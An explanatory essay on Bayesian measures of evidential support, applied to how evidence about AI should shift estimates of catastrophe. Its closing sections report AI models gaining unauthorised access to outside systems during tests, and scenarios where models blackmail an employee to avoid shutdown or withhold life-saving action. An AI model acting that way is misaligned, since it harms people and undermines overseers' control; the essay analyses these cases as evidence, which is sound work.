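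|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 0.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Second | 9.1% | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Third | 50.0% | 40.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Fourth | 90.9% | 40.9 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Fifth | 99.0% | 8.1 | 1.1 | 10 |

The five reports are equally good, but only l gives them all the same score. On d, the third and fourth score far higher than the first and last. For a likelihood ratio of 10, the rise in probability is greatest when the prior is about 24%, where a single report adds 52 percentage points. On r, each report scores lower than the one before.

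This is why l lets people add up independent evidence. "Independent" here means that, for anyone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true, one report would not change the probability of another. The likelihood ratios of such reports multiply, so their logarithms add:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + l for the first report + l for the second, and so on.

With logarithms to base 10, each report in the table scores 1, and the prior odds of 1 to 999 have a logarithm of about −3. Three reports bring the total to roughly 0, which means even odds. The order of the reports doesn't matter, and someone can assess each one without knowing about the others.

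The other two measures add up only in a weaker sense. The rises in the table sum to the total rise, from 0.1% to 99.0%, but you can't calculate the fourth rise without knowing how much the first three reports raised the probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a measure must give a piece of independent evidence the same score whatever the other evidence is, only l and measures that always give the same order as l qualify. Fitelson develops an account of independent evidence in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*.

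Ten articles about one hack, all based on the same company statement, are not independent and don't multiply the odds ten times.

### The probability of the evidence if there is no catastrophe

Calculating l from likelihoods requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. For a medical test, this is the false positive rate, which a laboratory can measure. For AI catastrophe, there is no comparable rate to measure, and "no catastrophe", like "no AI takeover", covers very different futures.

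Suppose an alarming incident has a probability of 60% if a catastrophe is coming, 10% if there will be no catastrophe because AI progress is about to stall, and 80% if there will be none because AI advances quickly but people keep it under control. Someone who thinks a stall accounts for three quarters of the no-catastrophe cases will put the probability of the incident, given no catastrophe, at 27.5%. The likelihood ratio is then 2.2, so the incident is evidence for catastrophe. Someone who thinks a stall accounts for only one quarter gets 62.5% and a likelihood ratio of 0.96, so the same incident is very weak evidence *against* catastrophe. The two agree about how probable the incident is in each of the three futures, and they might also have the same P(doom). So although l doesn't depend on the prior probability of catastrophe, it can depend on how a person divides up the remaining probability.

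*Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* examines a court case with a similar gap. The prosecution attributed a recorded sound to scraping, and the defence attributed it to rubbing. An expert had compared sounds but had not estimated how often sounds with different causes would be similar. Without that estimate, the likelihood ratio could favour either side.

Switching to d or r does not avoid the difficulty. Both use the posterior, and calculating the posterior from Bayes' theorem requires P(E), which is

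P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H).

The awkward term remains. People can skip the calculation by reporting their P(doom) before and after hearing some news, since all three measures follow from those two numbers. But the measures then describe how much the person changed their estimate, which may be too much or too little.

### Measure Z and the share of the possible rise

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, proposed a fourth measure, Z, which compares the rise in probability with the largest rise that was possible:

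Z = [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)] if the probability rises or stays the same.

If the probability falls, the denominator is P(H), since that is how far it could have fallen. So Z is 1 when the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 when it refutes it, and 0 when it makes no difference. This division is also why Huber's true hypotheses all approach the same score. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan had already used the same formula in 1975 in their work on early medical expert systems.

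Crupi and his co-authors derived Z while asking how a measure of support could extend deductive logic. They wanted every proof to score higher than any evidence that falls short of proof. Of the eight measures they had collected from earlier work, only the likelihood ratio met this condition. They then divided each of the other seven, including d and r, by the value it would have if the evidence proved or refuted the hypothesis, and the result was Z in every case. For example, the ratio measure can be written as posterior / prior − 1. Dividing this by its largest possible value, 1 / prior − 1, gives (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior).

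In the AI example, Z is 0.04 for update A, 0.90 for B and 0.43 for C, which gives the same ranking as d. But the two measures can rank updates differently. A rise from 90% to 99% is smaller by d than the rise from 30% to 60%, at nine percentage points against 30, but it is far larger by Z because it covers nine tenths of the distance to certainty. Like d, Z depends on the prior. The five equally good reports score 0.01, 0.08, 0.45, 0.82 and 0.89, so each one seems stronger than the last.

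### Which measure matches people's judgements

The same paper tested the measures against data from an earlier experiment. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns at random for each of 26 participants. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. Participants saw ten balls drawn without replacement. After each draw, they judged how much it affected the hypotheses that the urn was A and that it was B.

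The measures rank the evidence from two black balls drawn in a row differently. The first ball is twice as probable from urn A as from urn B, so it raises the probability of A from 50% to 67%. The second has a likelihood ratio of 29/14, or about 2.07, and raises the probability to 81%. The second ball is weaker evidence than the first by d and r, very slightly stronger by l, and clearly stronger by Z, at 0.42 against 0.33.

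Crupi and colleagues calculated how well each measure's scores correlated with each participant's ten judgements, then averaged these correlations across participants. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Hypothesis: urn A | Hypothesis: urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Posterior / prior | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Difference | 0.57 | 0.59 |
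| Posterior probability alone | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The bottom row matters most for the distinction between incremental and absolute confirmation. When participants were asked about the effect of a draw, Z and the likelihood ratio both predicted their answers reliably better than the posterior did, so participants were not simply reporting how probable the hypothesis had become. People can therefore distinguish support from probability, at least when the question is clear and the evidence is the draw of a coloured ball.

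The results for Z and the likelihood ratio were much closer. Z did better for 18 of the 26 participants on each hypothesis, but the difference in average correlation was statistically reliable only for urn B, and barely so there. The test used versions of l and r without logarithms. These rank evidence in the same order as the logarithmic versions, but correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores, so the logarithmic versions might have done better or worse. The authors do not suggest that people do these calculations in their heads, and they call for more research outside the urn setting.

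In a more recent experiment, reported in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026) asked 279 people to read short everyday dialogues in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. Participants estimated the probability of "yes" before and after reading the answer, and rated how relevant the answer was. A measure based on the likelihood ratio predicted the ratings better than the change in probability or two measures from information theory. This result again favours measuring changes in odds rather than in percentage points, although the experiment did not test Z, and relevance is not quite the same as support.

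All the measures assume that support depends only on the probabilities of the evidence and the hypothesis, but *Determinants of confirmation* (Tentori, Crupi and Osherson, 2007) showed experimentally that people's judgements of support sometimes violate this assumption. Warstadt and his co-authors found one likely reason. Participants sometimes rated an answer as relevant even though it had not changed their probability, and the ratings were easier to predict when the researchers also considered how committed people were to their estimates. If a forecaster starts with a guess that P(doom) is 10%, spends a year studying the question, and still says 10% but with much more confidence, then d, r, l and Z all give the year's evidence a score of zero.

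## Fitelson's results and the dispute over the right measure

Two people who disagree about which evidence is stronger may disagree only about how to measure strength. *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* (Fitelson 1999) examines seven well-known philosophical arguments about confirmation and finds that each is valid on some measures and invalid on others, a property called *measure sensitivity*. Fitelson calls such arguments enthymemes, or arguments with an unstated premise, because they assume a measure without defending it.

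### Four measures and seven arguments

Fitelson compares d, r and l with a fourth measure, which Carnap proposed:

**Carnap's measure** = P(H and E) − P(H) × P(E).

This is the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, minus what that probability would be if they were unrelated. It equals d multiplied by the probability of the evidence, so it gives low scores to surprising evidence.

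No two of the four measures rank all cases alike. The three updates on AI catastrophe showed this for d, r and l, and an example with a deck of cards shows that Carnap's measure differs from all three. Someone draws a card, and the hypothesis is that it is a spade. Learning that the card is black raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2, while learning that it is the queen of spades raises it to 1. The queen is stronger evidence according to d, r and l, but Carnap's measure gives 1/8 to "black" and only 3/208, about a ninth as much, to "queen of spades".

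The most ambitious of the seven arguments is Popper and David Miller's 1983 attempt to show that inductive support is impossible. Fitelson discusses Donald Gillies's version of it. Any hypothesis H is equivalent to the conjunction of "H or E" and "H or not-E", where E is the evidence. E entails "H or E", so its support for that half is purely deductive. Any inductive support must therefore be for "H or not-E", but E can never raise the probability of that half.

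With the cards, learning "black" raises the probability of "spade or black" from 1/2 to 1 and lowers that of "spade or not black" from 3/4 to 1/2. The two changes add up to 1/4, which is the rise in the probability of "spade". The argument against all inductive reasoning needs the changes to add up this way, because it treats the support for H as the sum of a deductive part and an inductive part. It therefore depends on measuring support by subtraction, since the sum works on d and on Carnap's measure but not on r or l. On r, the two halves change by factors of 2 and 2/3, which multiply to 4/3, while the probability of "spade" doubles. On l, the support for the first half is infinite.

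Two more arguments try to solve a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but they seem to support "all emeralds are green" much better than "all emeralds are grue". Sober argues that both hypotheses entail the observations, but the green one gains more support because it was more probable beforehand. This is true on d, l and Carnap's measure, but on r the two hypotheses gain the same amount. Eells's solution does not require the hypotheses to entail the observations, but it fails on both r and l.

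"All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe seems to support it. Paul Horwich replies that a black raven supports the hypothesis more, because it leaves the hypothesis more probable than a white shoe does. He explains in a similar way why varied experiments support a theory better than repetitions of a single one. Both arguments assume that, of two pieces of evidence for the same hypothesis, the one that gives it a higher posterior probability supports it more. Carnap's measure breaks this rule, as the queen of spades example shows.

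The remaining two arguments concern irrelevant conjunction, where someone adds to a hypothesis a claim that the evidence has no bearing on. The table lists all seven arguments and what each requires of a measure.

| Argument | What the measure must do | d | r | l | Carnap's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillies's version of Popper and Miller | Support for H is the sum of the support for "H or E" and for "H or not-E" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
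| Rosenkrantz on irrelevant conjunction | If H entails E, adding X multiplies the support by P(X given H) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Earman on irrelevant conjunction | If H entails E, adding X reduces the support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eells on grue | If E is improbable and H leads a rival by more when E is true than when it is false, H gets more support | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sober on grue | If two hypotheses entail E, the one with the higher prior gets more support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
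| Horwich on ravens | For one hypothesis, a higher posterior means more support | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horwich on varied evidence | The same | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only d validates all seven arguments in the table. Fitelson concluded that there were compelling reasons to prefer d to r, but that nobody had given a compelling reason to prefer d to l, and he later favoured l. Counting how many arguments each measure validates would not settle which measure is right, because validating an argument supports a measure only if the argument's conclusion is believable. For example, d validates the addition in Popper and Miller's argument, but few Bayesians would count that in its favour.

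### Adding an irrelevant claim

The problem of irrelevant conjunction first arose for an older theory, hypothetico-deductivism, according to which evidence confirms any hypothesis that entails it. If a hypothesis H entails evidence E, then "H and X" also entails E, whatever claim X is. The philosopher Clark Glymour gave the example of the Stark effect, the splitting of spectral lines in an electric field. It confirms quantum mechanics, but on this theory it also confirms quantum mechanics combined with the claim that the president of the Mormon church is infallible.

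Bayesians face the same result, since the evidence raises the probability of the conjunction too. They usually reply that the conjunction gets less support than the original hypothesis, but whether this is true depends on the measure of support.

Fitelson's example again uses a card drawn from a deck. The evidence E is that the card is black, the hypothesis H is that it is a spade, and the added claim X is that it has a certain rank, such as ace. The card's color gives no information about its rank.

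| | "Spade" | "Ace of spades" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/4 | 1/52 |
| Posterior | 1/2 | 1/26 |
| Difference | 1/4 | 1/52 |
| Posterior / prior | 2 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 51/25, or 2.04 |

The ratio stays the same because it equals P(E | H) / P(E). A spade is certain to be black, and so is the ace of spades, so adding the rank changes neither number. The difference falls by a factor of 13 because only one spade in 13 is an ace. The likelihood ratio falls because "not the ace of spades" includes the other twelve spades. A black card is therefore more probable if the card is not the ace of spades (25/51) than if it is not a spade (1/3).

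Defenders of d and l can both say that the irrelevant claim reduces confirmation, but on l the reduction has a limit. If someone also adds that it will rain tomorrow and that a certain horse will win a race, d keeps shrinking towards zero, while l approaches 2, the value of the ratio measure, without falling below it. So on l, evidence can support an absurdly long hypothesis almost as much as a moderately long one.

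In 2002 Fitelson extended the result to evidence that the hypothesis makes probable but does not entail. This is the usual case with AI, since no hypothesis about catastrophe entails that a particular incident will happen. His proof required X to be independent of H, of E and of their conjunction. Hawthorne and Fitelson showed that a weaker condition is enough in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (2004). They count X as irrelevant if P(E | H and X) = P(E | H), meaning that adding X to H does not change how strongly one should expect E. For example, let H be that a coin is fair, E that the first toss lands heads, and X that the second does. X may be relevant to whether the coin is fair, but it is an irrelevant conjunct under the newer definition because, if the coin is fair, the second toss has no bearing on the first.

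With this definition, evidence that supports H always supports "H and X" as well. If X is not certain given H, the support is smaller on d and l and the same on r. On d the reduction has a simple form:

d for "H and X" = P(X | H) × d for H.

Hawthorne and Fitelson reject an easier solution, according to which evidence supports H more than "H and X" because H is more probable given the evidence. This solution confuses "confirms more" with "leaves more probable", the mistake Popper exposed with his die example.

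*Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, a 2013 post on the Error Statistics blog, agrees with Glymour that reducing the conjunction's support "scarcely solves the real problem". The complaint is reasonable if confirming a conjunction is supposed to give each part some support. But evidence can raise the probability of a conjunction without supporting the added claim, as in the example of the raven and Hooke's law. It can likewise raise the probability of an AI takeover story without supporting the details added to it.

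### Sober's example against the ratio measure

Irrelevant conjunction is one reason many philosophers reject r. Another is Sober's comparison of two increases in probability. In the version Fitelson discusses, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.09 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.00009 to 0.0009, so the ratio is 10 in both cases.

| | 0.09 to 0.9 | 0.00009 to 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|
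| Posterior / prior | 10 | 10 |
| Difference | 0.81 | 0.00081 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 91 | about 10 |

The measure r gives both hypotheses the same support, although the first has gone from unlikely to very likely and the second still has less than one chance in a thousand. The first gets a thousand times as much support as the second on d, and also clearly more on l.

Fitelson replies that an appeal to intuition here may beg the question. Defenders of r think that support is the factor by which evidence multiplies a probability, so on their view the two cases are equal, and anyone who finds this absurd has already rejected r. People with this intuition may also be responding to absolute confirmation, since the first hypothesis ends up probable.

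Roberto Festa calls the general pattern the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that "unto every one that hath shall be given". If evidence multiplies the probabilities of two hypotheses by the same factor, a measure that shows the effect gives more support to the one that was more probable beforehand. For a factor Q, the difference measure equals P(H) × (Q − 1), so it grows with the prior. In *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties*, Roche (2014) confirms that d and l show the effect for supporting evidence and that r does not, but he corrects Festa's account of evidence that refutes a hypothesis.

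Irrelevant conjunction follows the same pattern. Adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis lowers its prior but doesn't change the factor by which the evidence multiplies that prior, so a measure assigns less support to the longer hypothesis only if it assigns more support to hypotheses with higher priors when the factor is the same. The two standard objections to r are therefore not independent evidence against it, and someone who finds Sober's example unconvincing has little reason to find the ace of spades example more convincing.

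### When the evidence counts against the hypothesis

Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, found a harder version of the problem, which they introduce with two invented scientists. Dr. Hardwork tells Dr. Cheap that new evidence counts heavily against his hypothesis. Dr. Cheap answers that he has another hypothesis, unrelated to the evidence, and that the evidence counts less heavily against the two together. By adding more such hypotheses, he can make the evidence count as little against the combination as he likes.

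An invented example shows both versions of the problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and a one-in-seven chance that such a catastrophe would begin on a Tuesday. An alarming finding has a probability of 60% if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if not. For a reassuring finding, the probabilities are reversed. The day of the week on which a catastrophe would begin doesn't affect the probability of either finding.

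| Measure | Alarming: catastrophe | Alarming: catastrophe on a Tuesday | Reassuring: catastrophe | Reassuring: catastrophe on a Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, in percentage points | +22.9 | +3.3 | −12.3 | −1.8 |
| Posterior / prior | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2.22 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Z | 0.29 | 0.03 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

After the alarming finding, d and l give the longer hypothesis less support than the shorter one, as most Bayesians want. But after the reassuring finding, they also make the evidence against the longer hypothesis weaker. Its likelihood ratio is 0.38, which is closer to 1, the value for irrelevant evidence, than the shorter hypothesis's 0.33. The ratio measure has the opposite fault. Under it, adding the irrelevant claim does not weaken the evidence against the hypothesis, but it does not reduce the support from favorable evidence either.

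Crupi and Tentori prove that, on each of the eight measures they list, including d, r, l and Carnap's, adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis either leaves the support for it undiminished or weakens the evidence against it. Measure Z does neither. When evidence supports a hypothesis, Z divides the rise in probability by the distance from the prior probability to certainty, which is larger for the longer hypothesis. When evidence counts against a hypothesis, Z equals the ratio of posterior to prior probability, minus 1, which the added claim leaves unchanged.

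Fitelson suggested to Crupi and Tentori that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis should weaken the force of evidence both for and against it. Dr. Cheap's claim would then be correct and harmless. This view is easiest to defend for d, since a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 2.9% cannot lose 12.3 percentage points. Crupi and Tentori object that such weakening conflicts with the analogy between confirmation and deductive logic. If evidence refutes H, it also refutes "H and X", so both should get the lowest possible score even though X is irrelevant.

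Their objection succeeds against a principle that covers every case. But Brössel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, considers a version that excludes evidence that refutes the hypothesis. The measure l satisfies this version and still gives every refuted hypothesis the lowest score. A defender of l can therefore accept dilution without giving up the analogy with logic.

Fitelson later argued against Z in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021). Z has a known weakness when evidence counts against a hypothesis, because it then ignores how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. It therefore violates the principle, which many people find obvious, that if two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence should favour the one whose negation makes it less probable. Roche reports that Glass and McCartney reject Z for this reason.

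In the Tuesday example, both hypotheses give the reassuring finding a probability of 20%. If there is no catastrophe, its probability is 60%, but if there is no catastrophe on a Tuesday, it is only about 53%, because there might still be one on another day. The principle therefore requires the finding to count less against a catastrophe on a Tuesday than against a catastrophe. Dr. Hardwork finds this absurd, so nobody can consistently accept both the principle and Dr. Hardwork's intuition. It seems better to keep the principle, since it applies to evidence of every kind, while the intuition may come from the suspicion that Dr. Cheap is trying to rescue a failed theory. Adding claims does not rescue his theory, because each one makes his hypothesis less probable.

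### Choosing a measure by its principles

Examples have not settled the dispute, so some philosophers start from general principles. For each of the main measures, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a principle that singles out that measure and any others that always rank cases in the same order.

| Measure | Principle that singles it out |
|---|---|
| d | Adding an incompatible alternative to a hypothesis increases its support exactly when the evidence makes the alternative more probable |
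| r | Evidence supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when the first makes it more probable |
| l | A piece of independent evidence gives the same support whatever other evidence is already in |
| Z | Support and opposition have the same symmetries as entailment and refutation in deductive logic |

No measure can satisfy any two of the principles for d, r and l, though each principle sounds reasonable. Suppose that at most one of two AI catastrophes can happen, one through misuse and the other through power-seeking AI. A finding raises the probability of the first from 1% to 10% and of the second from 30% to 35%, so the probability that one or the other happens rises from 31% to 45%. On d, the finding supports "one or the other" more than misuse alone, by 14 percentage points against 9. On l, it supports "one or the other" far less, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 against 11. Anyone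 who uses l because it adds up independent evidence has to accept results like this one.

Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues for l by requiring a measure of support to do more than rank findings. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished scales that only put things in order from scales on which the distances between values also mean something. Celsius is the second kind, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Vassend shows that if support must be measurable on at least this kind of scale, the resulting conditions leave l as the only good candidate. His argument matters to anyone who says that one finding adds twice as much support as another, but it has less force for someone who only wants to know which adds more.

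José Zalabardo also defends l, by elimination. He rejects d because of Schlesinger's example of an aircraft whose risk of crashing rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. He rejects r because it ignores how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Glass and McCartney defend the same conclusion with a weaker version of one of his requirements. Roche replies that "increase in probability" is vague and sets out four ways of making it precise. Each compares the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence with some other probability involving that hypothesis. He argues that l is inadequate on all four. If he is right, l does not measure the size of an increase in probability, though it may still measure something worth knowing.

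### Why no measure can validate every argument

In 1999 a philosopher could have kept all seven of Fitelson's arguments by adopting the difference measure, d. Brössel later tested nine measures against six requirements, drawn from arguments about irrelevant conjunction, the ravens, the analogy with logic and the value of well-confirmed theories. None met all six, so adopting any one of these measures would mean giving up at least one requirement. The measures d and l each failed only one, though not the same one.

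The requirement that d fails is *Logicality*, under which evidence must give the highest possible score to any hypothesis it entails and the lowest possible score to any it refutes. On d, a hypothesis whose probability rises from 25% to 100% scores higher than one whose probability rises from 50% to 100%, even though the evidence entails both.

The requirement that l fails is *Continuity*, which comes from Huber's attempt to explain why well-confirmed theories are worth having. It requires that if two hypotheses are almost equally probable given the evidence, the evidence should more strongly support the more informative one, meaning the one that was less probable beforehand.

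No measure can meet both requirements, whatever its formula. Learning that a card is the queen of spades proves both that it is a spade and that it is black. Logicality therefore requires the same top score for both hypotheses, but continuity requires a higher score for "spade", because both are now certain and "spade" was less probable beforehand.

The conflict has limited bearing on arguments about AI. No evidence about future catastrophes amounts to proof or refutation, so Logicality does not directly apply. The measure l violates Continuity only when posteriors are close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change in probability is a large change in odds. A forecaster whose estimates stay between 5% and 60% will rarely run into this problem, but one who is nearly certain that a catastrophe will or won't happen may run into it often.

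### One measure, several, or only what holds on all

Philosophers have drawn three conclusions from these results. Monists think that only one measure is correct and that some attractive arguments are therefore invalid. According to Brössel, a monist who wants to lose as little as possible can choose d and give up the analogy with deductive logic, or choose l and give up Huber's reason for preferring well-confirmed theories. Monists have not agreed on which measure is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists recent defences of d, l and Z, and reports a near-consensus only against r.

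Pluralists think the measures answer different questions. Hájek and Joyce give the example of Ellen, a randomly chosen citizen of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. The hypothesis is that she is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist raises its probability from 99.2% to 100%, and so does learning that she is a Catholic, so the two facts support the hypothesis equally on d, r and l.

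But another measure compares the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence is true with its probability if the evidence is false. If Ellen is not a Baptist, the probability that she is not a Buddhist drops to 20%, but if she is not a Catholic, it hardly changes. On this measure, her being a Baptist is much better evidence than her being a Catholic. This measure shows how much the estimate depends on whether the evidence is true, while the other shows how far the evidence moved the estimate. A forecaster might want to know both for a claim such as that AI progress will continue at its present pace.

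Pluralism has a good precedent in the distinction between incremental and absolute confirmation, which ended a dispute between people who were using one word for two concepts. Carnap thought that such "vehement but futile" controversies had happened repeatedly in science. Brössel finds pluralism attractive but says its defenders must show that confirmation theory needs more than one measure and explain which measures to exclude. Without such limits, anyone whose argument fails on the familiar measures could look for another measure on which it succeeds.

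A more cautious approach is to accept only conclusions that hold on every reasonable measure, but this requires deciding which measures are reasonable. Festa and Cevolani examined the principles that philosophers have proposed linking support to the probability of the evidence, and found that none holds on all incremental measures. Very few conclusions hold if every measure counts, so anyone who wants more has to exclude some measures and defend the choice. In practice people use a short list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia does with d, l and Z.

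### What a robust argument about AI risk requires

Comparing findings from the same prior probability can avoid most of these difficulties in arguments about AI risk. Suppose instead that someone's P(doom) rose from 2% to 6% after one finding and later from 20% to 40% after another. Calling the later finding the strongest evidence yet is true on d, because it raised the probability by 20 percentage points and the earlier one raised it by 4. The claim is false on r, where the later finding has a factor of 2 and the earlier one a factor of 3, and on l, where the likelihood ratios are about 2.7 for the later finding and 3.1 for the earlier one.

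The disagreement disappears if both findings start from the same prior. From 20%, the later finding raises the probability to 40%, and the earlier one would have raised it to about 44% if its likelihood ratio had stayed the same. The earlier finding is then stronger on d, r, l and Z. The later one produced a bigger jump only because it came when the probability was closer to 50%.

Comparing how much one finding supports two different hypotheses takes more care. All four measures agree that it supports the first more than the second if the finding is more probable when the first is true than when the second is true, and less probable when the first is false than when the second is false. If only one of these conditions holds, the measures may disagree. Someone who argues that a failed safety test supports "AI systems will seek power" more than "companies will release unsafe systems" should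 therefore estimate how often such tests would fail if each hypothesis were true and if each were false.

Some claims still depend on the choice of measure. Anyone making one should name the measure and give a reason for using it, such as calculating expected losses (for d) or combining independent findings (for l). The ratio measure is the hardest to defend for ranking evidence by strength. Announcements that a new finding has "doubled the risk" also rely on this measure, and they leave out how large the risk was to begin with.

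None of this affects the posterior itself, which depends only on the prior and the likelihoods.

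## How much evidence it takes to make catastrophe probable

Many modest findings can together make a catastrophe probable even if its prior probability is low, but only if each one adds evidence that the others do not.

### From one in a thousand to one in ten

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a rough calculation of how much evidence different views about AI require. He was commenting on Buck (2020), *How good is humanity at coordination?*, a post about whether the absence of nuclear war since 1945 shows that people handle dangerous technology well. Knowing nothing else, Shah would give a probability of about 0.1% to the claim that an accident with a particular powerful technology will directly cause human extinction, because the claim singles out one technology among many and people generally try not to go extinct. For AI, he had raised his estimate to about 10% in light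 of technical arguments and arguments about how poorly humanity might respond.

The arguments had raised the odds from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. The table shows how much the odds have to grow from other priors to reach other levels.

| Prior | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 81 |

Someone who starts at 0.1% therefore needs about two factors of ten to reach 10%, three to reach 50% and four to reach 90%.

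Shah used the numbers to show that he and his opponents agreed that the arguments greatly raise the probability of extinction, but disagreed about how much. He did not claim to have arrived at 10% this way. Someone at 90% who shares Shah's prior must think the arguments multiply the odds by 81 times as much as he does. In percentage points he seems close to the sceptics, about 10 points above the prior and 80 points below 90%. But measured by how much the odds are multiplied, he is more than halfway from the prior to 90%, because reaching 10% takes a factor of 111 and going from there to 90% takes a further factor of 81.

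This is why single examples of things going wrong did not move him. When people offered them, he was tempted to ask, "where do you think the 10% comes from?" If things did not often go wrong in the world, his estimate would have stayed near 0.1%. Another example of a kind he had already taken into account could not raise it again. To move him from 10% to 50%, his opponents needed evidence that would multiply the odds by nine.

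The 0.1% prior is open to dispute. Someone who compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species, rather than to other technologies, might start at 1% or 10% and would then need much less evidence to reach even odds. But that higher prior would already reflect the reasons for thinking AI is unlike other technologies, so it would be a mistake to count them again as evidence.

### Ten reports with one cause

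Suppose ten reports each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, which raises a probability of 0.1% to about 98%.

Now suppose ten laboratories ran the same test scenario, and something in its wording triggered the alarming behaviour in every model. Anyone who had read the first report would expect the other nine whether or not the hypothesis was true. Those nine therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the first report changes the odds, multiplying them by 3, so the probability rises from 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

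Most real cases lie in between, and you have to work out each report's likelihood ratio assuming you already know the earlier ones. If that ratio is only 1.2 for each report after the first, the ten together multiply the odds by about 15, and the probability reaches 1.5%. The same ten reports can therefore leave a hypothesis very improbable or make it nearly certain, depending on how they came about.

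Four incidents at Anthropic, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, show how a common cause can arise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Four such incidents in unrelated settings would be much stronger evidence about how Claude models behave in general.

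### Successes picked from many tries

The strength of the evidence a report provides also depends on how the report reached the reader. Suppose a bad behaviour appears in 5% of trials if some hypothesis is true and in 1% if it is false. A researcher who plans a single trial and observes the behaviour has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 36%.

Another researcher runs 200 trials and reports only that the behaviour appeared at least once. The probability of this is almost 100% if the hypothesis is true, but still 87% if it is false (1 − 0.99^200). The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, so the same reader's probability for the hypothesis rises from 10% to 11%.

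Running many trials would give far better evidence than running one, provided the researcher reported the full count. Ten successes in 200 trials would favour the hypothesis by a factor of about 3,900, while two would count against it by a factor of about 140. But the researcher could publish the same shocking transcript in either case, so a reader who sees only the transcript cannot tell whether the full results support the hypothesis.

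Anthropic reports that it found three of the four incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth by checking some that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity, which is also evidence. But four in 481 million would be a misleading rate, because the first stage of that search selected only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, based on signs of internet access such as public web addresses. A useful rate would count only occasions when a model could have broken into a real system.

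The evidence we see can also be biased by the fact that we survived to see it. In the discussion of Buck's post, Shah argued that the lack of really bad disasters so far implies that something prevents them, even if nobody knows what it is. A commenter, Vaniver, objected that if almost everyone had died, there would probably be nobody left to notice. Shah replied that no man-made disaster had killed even 10% of humanity, though a disaster of that size would have left most people alive to observe it. He accepted that this reply is weaker if most dangers either kill everyone or do little harm.

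### Anthropic's agentic misalignment study

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of *agentic misalignment*, in which AI agents take harmful actions against the wishes of the people they work for. The study tested 16 major models, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed each model in a simulated company, gave it a goal and access to sensitive information, and then threatened its goal or its continued operation. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from company emails that an employee is having an affair, and can blackmail him to avoid being shut down. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) mentions a more extreme scenario, in which some models withheld an action that would have saved a life.

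*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives the blackmail rates as 79% to 96%. The rates changed substantially with the threat and the options available to the model, so these figures do not describe how often models blackmail people in general. The same paper mentions a later experiment on ten models in which providing an outside channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%.

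A rate of 96% is only half of a likelihood ratio. Suppose the hypothesis is that models tend to protect themselves at people's expense in ordinary use. If it is true, they might blackmail the employee in 96% of trials. If it is false, and the models are only completing a story in the way its details suggest, they might still do so in 80%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If models without the tendency would blackmail him in only 4% of trials, the ratio is 24. The 80% and the 4% are invented, and the study's headline rates cannot show which is closer to the truth. A high rate is weak evidence for the tendency if the scenario pushes almost any model towards blackmail.

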